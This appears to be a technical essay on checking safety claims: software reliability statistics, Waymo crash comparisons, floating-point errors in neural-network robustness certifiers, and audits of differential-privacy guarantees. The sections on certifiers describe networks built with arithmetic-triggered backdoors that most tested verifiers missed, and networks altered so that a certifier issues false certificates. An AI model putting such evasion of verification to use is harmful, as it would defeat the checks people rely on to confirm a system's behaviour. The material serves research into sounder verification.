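By 2011, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Ten thousand simulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. The weak points of such a test are the simulation and the program that checks the answers. Suppose a sensor ices up in a particular way once in 100 million flight hours, and the flight software always fails when it does. This fault alone gives a failure rate of 10^-8 per hour, ten times the limit. If the simulator's designers did not think of that kind of icing, the test will miss the fault however long it runs, because a longer test reduces only statistical error and this error is systematic.

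### Software that may have no faults

The main reply to these arguments starts from the fact that developers of critical software try to remove every dangerous fault. Bertolino and Strigini point out that evidence that they had succeeded would be worth far more than a low measured failure rate. A program with any constant failure rate above zero will fail if it runs for long enough. But someone who is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults can be at least 90% sure that it will complete any number of flights without a dangerous failure, because a program without such faults never fails dangerously.

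*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) combined this idea with test results in a method now known as conservative Bayesian inference. An expert gives only one or two probabilities, because few people can give a believable probability for every possible failure rate. The method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those answers.

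In one of their examples, an expert is 99% sure that a program fails on fewer than 1 demand in 2,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the program has to act. In the worst case, the program has a 99% chance of failing on 1 demand in 2,000 and a 1% chance of failing every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then 1.05%, mostly because of the 1% chance that the program always fails. Fifty demands without failure rule out that possibility, and the worst case falls to 0.057%. But further successes cannot bring it below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, because the worst-case prior gives no weight to any lower rate.

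If the expert also gives some probability to the program having no faults, this floor disappears. Let q be that probability, and suppose the expert says nothing about the failure rate of a faulty program. Let u be the probability that the faulty program would run for t hours without failing. After t clean hours,

P(failure in the next t hours) = (1 − q)u(1 − u)/(q + (1 − q)u)

For q = 0.9, the worst value of u is about 0.49, and the probability of failure is then 2.6%. The program therefore has at least a 97.4% chance of running for as long again, compared with 50% in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation. Its chance of running for ten times as long is at least 92.7%, compared with 9% in theirs.

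The method helps much less when the target is a numerical failure rate than when it is the verbal rule about the life of a fleet. With q = 0.9, bringing the worst-case probability of failure in the next hour down to 10^-9 takes about 39 million hours without a failure, or 4,500 years on one unit. The prior that treats all rates as equally plausible requires a billion hours, about 25 times as many.

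The result depends on the evidence for the 90% figure. Bertolino and Strigini consider such a figure plausible for a program of a few lines that compares one sensor reading with a threshold, or where a proof rules out one specific kind of failure. Ideally, the expert would know how many similar programs from the same developer had turned out to have no faults, but Bertolino and Strigini found that nobody was collecting these statistics. "No faults" also has to mean that the program does what the aircraft needs, not just that it meets its specification. For a language model that gives every harmful response some small probability, q is zero, so the method offers no such gain.

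The tests must also resemble real use, and whoever checks the answers must notice every failure. A short realistic test is still worth running when the prior is high. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy its first mission, and one realistic test could have exposed it.

### Targets within reach

A less strict limit is much easier to demonstrate. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Regulators accepted the software at that level, and extensive testing later supported the figure with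 high confidence. Demonstrating a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure.

Driving is another case where the target is within reach. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they caused no more deaths than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives

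2.996/(1.09 × 10^-8) = 275 million miles

without a death, for 95% confidence. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Using the 2022 rate of 1.34 quoted in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the distance is about 224 million miles. To measure a death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, a fleet would need to drive far enough to expect about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

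At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death every 3.7 million hours, a rate some 270 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure in an aircraft. Crashes that injure people without killing them are much more common, so a fleet's operators can measure the rate of those crashes first.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Data on its own crashes come from federally required reports, and the human rates come from police records. Waymo excludes freeways from the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash of the relevant severity involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

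The published percentages and differences imply the counts below. The intervals are exact 95% Poisson intervals, calculated here as if the human rates were known without error.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

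The reduction in injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found a reduction of 80%.

The choice of human benchmark could change these figures by more than the statistical error. Police never hear of about a third of the crashes in which human drivers injure someone, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, below the interval in the table. Waymo also counts a crash as causing serious injury only if there is a police report, so there may have been more than three such crashes, though even ten would leave a reduction of 83%.

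*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study released as an unreviewed preprint by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They judged that this was true of only 22% of 736 incidents involving cars from all companies, including cars with a supervising driver.

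The institute's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The uncertainty from the crash count alone puts the reduction between roughly 60 and 75%. Rates ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little; in San Francisco the rate was 35% lower. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of what people report, much as a harmful-output rate depends on the judge. For injury crashes alone, the institute found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure, although the two used different methods to allow for unreported crashes.

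Both comparisons use an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, and both cover city streets with little or no snow. They also pool several years of software versions. Waymo acknowledges that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for a useful comparison, so the results describe the fleet's record rather than the current version's. Even so, crash counts reflect whatever the cars encountered on real streets, while a proof that a car keeps a safe following distance in a model of traffic covers only what the model includes.

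The evidence on fatal crashes is still inconclusive. Waymo's mileage has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes up to the end of 2024, but there has been at least one since, described in the Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove away. His death counts against Waymo if the claim covers every fatal crash involving one of its cars, but perhaps not if it covers only deaths that its software causes.

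Even if this was the only death in 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is 1.75 per 100 million miles, above the American average of 1.1 to 1.4. The lower bound is 0.02, so the data do not show whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers. The national average is a rough benchmark, because it includes freeways and counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts its own cars' involvement in crashes. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and does not report them as a separate category.

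Waymo does offer indirect evidence. In simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The large reduction in serious injuries also makes a higher death rate unlikely, unless the remaining crashes are unusually deadly. Inferring deaths from serious injuries is a much shorter extrapolation than the one from six repairs to 23, and more driving can test it. With one death, the upper bound on the death rate would fall to Kalra and Paddock's human rate at about 435 million miles.

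## Robustness proofs for neural networks and the arithmetic of real computers

A proof can cover every slightly altered picture of a stop sign, which no road test of a driverless car could do. Programs called verifiers or certifiers produce such proofs for neural networks. Most of these proofs assume that the network does its many multiplications and additions exactly. Real computers round most results, so a proved claim can be false for the network that people run.

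### How to prove local robustness

An image classifier turns an image x, which is a list of pixel values, into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. In symbols, local robustness at x for a radius r is the claim that

class(x′) = class(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images. Some researchers measure it by the largest change in any pixel, others by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The claim is only that the label stays the same, which can be true even if the label is wrong. No useful classifier can satisfy the claim for every image, because an image near the border between two classes is close to images on the other side. Verifiers therefore check one image at a time.

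A verifier can prove the claim by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose part of a network computes 2a − b, and the images within the radius allow a to lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier passes such ranges through every layer until it has a range for each class's score. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no image within the radius can change the label.

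The calculation ignores links between a and b, so the ranges are often too wide and the method fails to prove many true claims. It should still be sound, meaning that it never proves a false claim. Complete verifiers, which prove every true claim, usually pass the whole problem to a much slower optimisation solver.

A faster method uses a Lipschitz bound, a number L that limits how quickly the scores can change. Let m be the lead of the top class over a rival at x. If moving the input by a distance d changes this lead by at most L × d, the top class stays ahead everywhere within the radius whenever

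m > L × r

The certifier computes L by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. It does this once per network and can then check each image in milliseconds.

### Rounding and the order of operations

Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, fits into this format, but the next number after 2^24 that fits is 2^24 + 2. A computer that adds 1 to 2^24 rounds the result back to 2^24. Working from left to right, it therefore finds that

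2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0

but that

2^24 − 2^24 + 1 = 1

With 64-bit numbers both answers are 1, and the same problem first appears at 2^53.

Each unit in a network adds up many products, often hundreds, and the weights do not specify the order of addition. Software may choose one order for a single image and another for a batch of ten. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking such computations, adds that variations in scheduling can change the result from run to run. A set of weights therefore defines one function in real arithmetic, but the function a computer evaluates also depends on its number format, software and hardware.

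*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a network small enough to follow by hand. It takes one number x and has two weights, t and −t, where t is about 1.18 × 10^-38. Its scores are t·x and −t·x, so in real arithmetic it puts positive inputs in class 0 and negative inputs in class 1. If the scores are equal, it picks class 0.

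When x = −5 × 10^-8 and r = 4 × 10^-8, every input within the radius is negative, so the label is always 1 and the network is robust at x. The Lipschitz check agrees, because the lead is 2t × 5 × 10^-8 and L is 2t, so the lead exceeds Lr. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10^-45, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. At x, the exact scores are about 5.9 × 10^-46 in size, so both become zero and the network picks class 0. At −8 × 10^-8, which is within the radius, they are about 9.4 × 10^-46 in size, so they round to nonzero values and the network picks class 1. Because the network's choice changes within the radius, the robustness claim is false on the computer even though it is true in real arithmetic.

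Tobler and colleagues used this network to show that rounding can also cause errors in the certifier's own calculation. An earlier certifier, by Leino and colleagues, computed L for this network as 0 instead of 2t. It then certified every output at every radius, including outputs on the border between the classes.

### Counterexamples at the edge of the radius

Weights of 10^-38 are unusual, but rounding can also change the label in an ordinary network if two scores are nearly equal. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened an image to the point where MIPVerify still certified it but would not have if it were darker by one part in ten million. They then used MIPVerify to find the image within the radius that came closest to changing the label, and made tiny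 random changes to that image until the running network changed its label.

The search covered 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, each with five ways of computing the same network. It found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them, and the other four methods accounted for 8 to 18 each.

This result is less worrying because someone had to construct the darkened images. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, started from unaltered images and studied rounding in the certified radius itself. For a linear classifier, which classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum, a simple formula gives the exact distance to the border between the classes. If the computer rounds this distance up, the certified region extends slightly across the border. Jin and colleagues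 moved each input towards the border by the computed radius and tried many neighbouring floating-point values.

With random linear classifiers, this succeeded about half the time when ordinary software measured the distance between the two inputs. When the true distance had to lie within the certified radius, the rate fell to about 5%. Most of the successes were therefore not strict counterexamples, because the software had also rounded the distance down. The tests on neural networks used only the distance measured by software. One verifier, β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a very small network, and another, based on an optimisation solver, wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 for a larger one.

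These failures lie almost exactly at the edge of the certified region, but according to both papers, certifying a slightly smaller radius is not a reliable repair because the size of the error depends on the network and the data. Jin and colleagues say it is easy to construct a linear classifier for which even a radius 0.1 smaller is unsafe. They instead calculate a lower and an upper limit at every step, always rounding outwards, and report the lower limit as the radius. This reduced the success rate against random linear classifiers to zero.

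### Networks that respond to their environment

Even if a certifier rounds carefully, its proof may not hold for a deployed network whose outputs differ from those in real arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if every claim it proves holds for the network in real arithmetic, and practically sound if every claim it proves holds for all outputs the deployed network can produce, given the number format, the rounding and the possible orders of operations.

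To show how much the two can differ, they built networks with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. The trigger was the computer's arithmetic rather than a feature of the image. One unit computed 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the result determined whether the network gave wrong labels. On handwritten digits, the network was 98.11% accurate with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% accurate with 32-bit numbers. A second version was accurate with 32-bit numbers and inaccurate with 64-bit numbers.

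Other backdoors depended on the order of addition. One network with such a backdoor, running on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it received images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received them in batches of ten. The backdoor that was hardest to detect added 512 ones, then 2^24, then −2^24. In that order the total is 512, but if 2^24 is added first and −2^24 last, each 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0.

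Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All of them detected the backdoor that depended on batch size, but none detected the one that depended on number format or the hardest of those that depended on the order of addition. The last result is more debatable, because none of the eight environments they tried added the numbers in an order that triggered that backdoor. They argue that a verifier should still cover every possible order because it is hard to know which ones a complicated system will use, which is reasonable if a stranger supplied the network.

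The verifiers' proofs may be correct for the network in real arithmetic, but they omit details of computer arithmetic that matter in use. Szász and colleagues do not propose a practically sound verifier, and they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. For example, if a computer always adds numbers in the same known order, a verifier that calculates with ranges can follow that order.

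### A verified certifier and the rounding it left out

A certifier is a program, so it may also contain ordinary programming errors. Tobler and colleagues found two in Leino's certifier, apart from the rounding problem. Because of one error, repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next made the computed L far too small, although it barely changed the network's outputs. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 digit images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

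Tobler and colleagues replaced an unverified certification program with one that calculates with exact fractions, and used the program verifier Dafny to prove that the new code meets a specification of robustness. The new program certified almost as many images as the old one. But as they acknowledge, its specification still describes a network that computes with arithmetic on real numbers.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for counterexamples to this verified certifier and found them for all three networks from the 2025 paper, but at radii of about 10^-6 or less. They existed even though L overstates how quickly the scores change, which might have left enough room for rounding errors. At the radii people normally use, a search around every certified test image found none.

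Murray then altered the networks as an attacker might. In the digit network, he added a million to every unit's value in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect again at the output. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the computer loses much of the detail before the subtraction. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the search now found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 counterexamples for the clothing images and 370 for the colour photographs.

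A larger L would not solve this. It limits how much the scores change over a given distance, but rounding can make a score jump between two inputs however close they are. Murray's certifier keeps the value of L from real arithmetic and deals with rounding separately. It certifies x if, for every rival class,

computed lead at x − E₁ − L × r − E₂ > 0

E₁ is an upper limit on the rounding error in the computed lead at x, so subtracting it gives a lower limit on the exact lead there. Subtracting L × r then gives a lower limit on the exact lead at every image within the radius. E₂ is an upper limit on the rounding error at any of those images, so subtracting it gives a lower limit on the computed lead. If the result is positive, the computed label is the same for every image within the radius.

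To calculate E₁ and E₂, the certifier follows the error from layer to layer. Each layer stretches the error it receives and adds some of its own. Apart from a tiny allowance for numbers near zero, the error in a sum of n products is at most

(1 + 2^-24)^n − 1

times the sum of their sizes. For the 784 pixels of a digit image this factor is about 0.005%. The limit holds for any order of addition, so the certifier does not need to know which one the computer uses, although Murray's machine-checked proof covers only addition in sequence.

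The table gives the share of 10,000 test images that each method certified for the same three networks. The last column shows the effect of also running each network with 64-bit numbers before deployment and using the measurements to tighten the error limits.

| Images | Radius | Leino's unverified program | Tobler and colleagues | Murray | Murray, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 95.76% | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
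| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 83.70% | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 46.42% | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Proving the certifier's code correct lowered the certification rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Allowing for rounding in the network had little effect for digits and clothing, but removed more than half of the certificates for colour photographs. Murray attributes this loss to the task. The error limits grow with the size of the input, while L × r grows with the radius, and the colour photographs combine large inputs with a small radius. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since a network with the same design lost only 1.2 points on handwritten characters.

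Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate that his searches had found. It also certified nothing on the altered networks or on any network running with 16-bit numbers. It covers only computers that follow the standard rounding rules, which excludes some hardware shortcuts such as fused operations. A proof assistant checked the mathematics, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program.

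Other repairs change what people verify or run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes translating a network into C code so that a verifier can check the operations the computer will carry out. According to Murray, the largest network in that paper's benchmark has 170,000 parameters, and existing tools solve few of the benchmark's problems. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network's values to multiples of a fixed step, so that rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. The proof then matches the computer's arithmetic, but people have to use a different kind of network.

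### Refuting a claim about every image

A single counterexample refutes local robustness, and anyone with the same software and hardware can check it by running the network on the original image and the counterexample and comparing the labels. By contrast, refuting a proved limit on a probability, as in differential privacy, takes many runs and a statistical test. If the order of the computer's additions varies between runs, the label may not change every time, but one confirmed change is enough to refute robustness.

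The counterexample refutes the claim about the deployed network. Tobler and colleagues' theorem remains true of networks that compute in real arithmetic. The false auxiliary assumption is that the deployed network also computes in real arithmetic. The fault is harder to locate with MIPVerify because its solver also rounds, so the proof itself may be wrong.

Random sampling can give the claim little support because so many images lie within the radius. Jia and Rinard's radius for digits lets each of the 784 pixels change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if pixels can take only the usual 256 levels of brightness, at least 10^1109 images lie within the radius. If 3,000 images drawn at random from these all keep the label, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of images with a different label is 0.1%, which still allows 10^1106 counterexamples.

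A directed search is a more severe test than random sampling, but it can still miss counterexamples. Jia and Rinard's search failed in 238 cases, sometimes because the solver ran out of time, so those certificates may still be false. Murray's failure to find counterexamples for the unaltered networks is stronger evidence that there are none, because the same search found hundreds after he altered the networks. Like the artificial signals in the MICROSCOPE data, the altered networks show that the search can detect an effect of a certain size. The rounding errors in the unaltered networks are about a million times smaller, so the search might still miss a few counterexamples there.

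For 2,722 of the colour photographs, the older method gives a certificate but Murray's standard check does not, and the search found no counterexample. Measurements reduce this number to 1,317. It is still undecided whether the deployed network is robust at the remaining images.

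## Differential privacy: testing a proved bound by experiment

Differential privacy limits how much a program's output can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. Developers prove the limit, as they do for local robustness. But this limit concerns probabilities, so anyone who can run the program enough times can estimate them and check the limit by experiment. Some published limits have failed this check.

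### The definition and what it predicts

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person gives the true answer with probability 75% and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who has evaded tax as from someone who has not, so a single answer is only weak evidence about the person who gave it. The survey's organisers can still estimate how many people have evaded tax, because they know how often people give the wrong answer and can correct the total.

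Differential privacy extends this idea to any program that uses random numbers. Call two datasets neighbours if one person's record is the only difference between them. A program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D) ∈ S] + δ

One person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. For the survey, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. If both are zero, the record makes no difference to the output. If ε is 8, the record can make some outputs up to about 3,000 times as likely. Researchers often set δ at 10^-5.

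The definition predicts how well an attacker can do. Suppose an attacker sees the output and has to say whether a particular record was in the data. D′ contains the record and D does not. Let S be the set of outputs for which the attacker says yes. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the probability of a "yes" when the record was there, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the probability of a "yes" when it was not. The definition then gives

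TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

If ε is 0.21, for example, an attacker who wrongly says yes 1% of the time can rightly say yes at most about 1.23% of the time. This limit applies to every attacker, including one who knows all the other records, so one attack that exceeds it refutes the claim.

### How training can hide a record

Most private machine learning uses differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training takes a small batch of examples at a time and computes a gradient for each example, which is a list of numbers showing how to change the model's weights to reduce the error on that example. It then updates the weights using the average of these gradients.

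DP-SGD first clips the gradients, shortening any that are longer than a fixed length C to exactly C. It then sums them and adds random noise in proportion to C. One record can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. The proof combines what each step could reveal into an upper limit on ε for the whole training run.

### How to audit the claim

A privacy audit uses the prediction in reverse. The auditor picks a dataset and an extra record, known as a canary, and trains many models with the canary and many without it. An attack then guesses which models trained on the canary, usually by checking whether the model's error on it is below some threshold. Rearranging the inequality gives

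ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

The auditor can't put the observed rates directly into this formula. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attack with one true positive and no false positives. The formula then gives an infinite ε, although a single false positive in the next few trials could reduce the estimate to zero. Auditors therefore use a Clopper-Pearson lower bound for the true-positive rate and an upper bound for the false-positive rate. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the result is a lower bound on ε with at least 95% confidence.

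This limits what any audit can show. Suppose the auditor trains k models on each dataset and the attack is perfect, with k true positives and no false positives. The upper bound on the false-positive rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/k) ≈ 3.7/k

because the natural logarithm of 0.025 is about −3.7. The lower bound on the true-positive rate is 1 minus the same amount, which is close to 1, and δ is usually too small to matter. The highest lower bound on ε that the audit can produce is therefore about ln(k/3.7).

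| Models trained on each dataset | Upper bound on false-positive rate | Highest possible lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0037% | 10.2 |

Training ten times as many models raises this ceiling by only 2.3. A program that published its entire dataset would have an infinite ε, but an audit with 1,000 models on each side could show only that ε was at least 5.6. Even with a perfect attack, refuting a false claim that ε is 8 takes about 11,000 models on each side, though refuting a small claimed value takes far fewer.

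### A claim of 0.21 and a measurement of 2.79

Tramèr and colleagues audited a training method called backpropagation clipping, which Stevens, Ngong and colleagues had published with their code in 2022. The method clips values inside the network rather than each example's finished gradient. Its developers reported that a model trained this way recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at ε = 0.21 and δ = 10^-5.

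For the canary, the auditors took an image from the standard test set, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner. To choose the image, they tried 25 candidates, training 1,000 models with each one and another 1,000 without any. They then trained 2,000 more models to choose the threshold for the attack. They discarded all these models before the real test, to keep that test independent of these choices.

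For the test itself, they trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 ordinary training images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the canary. In the whole project, they trained more than 250,000 models. The attack gave a positive result for 174 of the models trained without the canary and 4,922 of those trained with it. At that false-positive rate, an ε of 0.21 allows about 216 true positives.

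Tramèr and colleagues allowed a probability of error of only 10^-10. At that level, the false-positive rate is below 0.274% and the true-positive rate is above 4.491%, so

ε > ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) = 2.79

At the usual 95% confidence, the same counts would put ε above about 3.2. The auditors calculated that 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim at 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

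The attack missed 95% of the models that had trained on the canary, and its overall accuracy was 52.4%, barely better than chance. An ε of 0.21 allows an accuracy of up to 55.2%, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The violation shows up in the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, because the models the attack flagged had nearly always trained on the canary.

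The auditors could not tell from the audit what had gone wrong, so they looked for the fault in the code. The program averaged the error over a batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's contribution by 4,096, and then clipped the contributions. One image could therefore still shift the result by the full clipping limit. But the code divided that limit by 4,096 when calculating how much noise to add, so the noise was 4,096 times too small.

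The developers accepted the finding and began to correct the noise, although the right amount made the model significantly less useful. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They also proposed a quick check for this kind of error, which the faulty program failed. If one example can shift a batch's gradient by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B examples cannot be longer than B × s.

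### Auditing with one training run

One graphics processor can train two of these digit models a minute, but nobody can train a large language model thousands of times for an audit. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) instead used many canaries in a single run. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains one model, and then guesses which canaries were included. The auditor can skip any canary for which the evidence is weak.

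Before training, the odds that a given canary is in the data are even. If δ is zero, the model can change these odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so the probability of a correct guess is at most

e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

A guess has at most a 73% chance of being right for ε = 1, and 98.2% for ε = 4. The guesses are not independent, because they all concern the same model. But Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor is no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than if the guesses were independent and each had this maximum chance of being right. The auditor can therefore use the binomial distribution again, with a correction if δ is positive. If 90 out of 100 guesses are right, the observed rate corresponds to an ε of 2.2, and the 95% lower bound on ε is 1.6.

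Steinke and colleagues tested the method on DP-SGD with 5,000 canaries among 50,000 small colour photographs. The auditor could see the weights after every step and insert artificial gradients. For proved upper bounds on ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. None of these contradicts a proof, but each leaves a wide range for the true value. They also tried several numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound, which they acknowledge reduces the confidence below 95%.

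One-run audits also have a maximum lower bound, about ln(r/3), which they reach when all r guesses are right. With 5,000 canaries this is at most 7.4, so the audit could not have refuted the claim of 8.

Weak attacks don't fully explain the wide gaps. Steinke and colleagues also tried their method on a simple calculation that adds normally distributed noise to each of 100,000 secret values. The exact ε for this calculation is 4.38 at δ = 10^-5. Their best lower bound was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510.

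In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026), which first appeared in 2025, three simple programs show where the method loses information. Each has an infinite ε, but the best possible one-run audit does little better than chance:

- A program that publishes one randomly chosen record destroys that person's privacy. But the auditor learns nothing about the thousands of other canaries and needs many good guesses to get a useful bound.
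- A program that publishes all its data with a small probability, and otherwise nothing, will probably publish nothing in the one run that the auditor sees.
- A program that reports only whether the number of ones in a list is odd or even reveals the last entry to someone who knows all the others. Differential privacy has to protect against such a person, but a one-run auditor has chosen every entry at random and has to guess them all.

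In principle, an audit with many runs avoids these limits. With the best datasets and attack, its lower bound approaches the true ε as the number of runs grows, although observing a rare disaster would still take many runs.

The problem with the odd-or-even program also affects DP-SGD, which adds many gradients together. In a simplified experiment with a proved ε of 2, Keinan and colleagues got an average lower bound of 0.49 when each canary affected a different weight. Putting eight canaries on each weight raised it to 0.62, because the auditor had more chances to make a confident guess. They also developed an adaptive version, in which the auditor learns the right answer after each guess and can subtract the effect of the canaries it has already guessed about before guessing about the next one. This raised the bounds further.

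### A division that the proofs left out

The backpropagation-clipping program did not implement the algorithm its developers had analysed. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, argue that many proofs for DP-SGD have the opposite fault, because they analyse a different algorithm from the one people use. The proofs end each step with the noisy sum of gradients, but most programs then divide this sum by a batch size before updating the weights.

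Dividing by a fixed number reveals nothing new, but many programs divide by the expected batch size, which they calculate from the number of records in the dataset. If a fifth person joins a dataset of four, the divisor grows by 25% and the noise in the result shrinks by a fifth. An attacker could hardly see this in a single noisy number, but a model with 26,000 weights produces 26,000 of them at every step, and the attacker can estimate the noise level from their spread to within about 0.4%. An attacker who knows the other records can therefore easily tell whether the fifth person is in the dataset.

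Wang and colleagues audited single training steps of four published methods, three of which use Opacus, a library from Meta. They compared datasets of four and five records in 10,000 trials, and for all four methods the lower bound on privacy loss was above the claimed limit. They say the audit takes too much computing for large datasets.

Useful models are trained on far more than five records, which makes the effect much smaller. With 60,000 records, one more person changes the noise by only 0.0017%. Even with the 1.5 million weights of the largest model considered, an attacker could measure the noise in one step only to within about 0.06%, so a single step would reveal very little. The effect could still add up over thousands of steps if the attacker sees them all.

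Wang and colleagues calculate that at this size, the guarantee for a single step is still noticeably weaker than the published one for three of the four methods. They add that a weaker guarantee does not prove that more information leaks, because their calculation may overstate the leak unless every record is in every batch. They also cite an earlier audit of Opacus by Cebere and colleagues, who measured an ε of about 2.5 on a small dataset where the library reported 1.2, but found the library's figure accurate for large datasets. The evidence against the published limits is therefore strong for tiny datasets but mostly theoretical for large ones.

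### When an audit finds almost nothing

If no audit contradicts the proof, the true ε probably lies between the audited lower bound and the proved upper limit. Developers have reason to hope it is near the lower bound, because training an accurate model can require a high upper limit. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results for a standard set of colour photographs, where models reached only 60% accuracy with a proved ε of about 1 and needed an ε of about 8 to exceed 80%. If the true ε is near 8, the protection is very weak.

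For ordinary DP-SGD, earlier audits with many runs produced lower bounds within about 30% of the proved limit, which suggests that the limit is not very loose. Modi and colleagues point out that these audits relied on shortcuts. Clopper-Pearson bounds make an audit much weaker unless the number of runs is very large, so auditors often pick the best of several attacks on the same data, or assume that the attacker's error rates follow a curve based on the normal distribution. Either shortcut can make the estimated ε too high.

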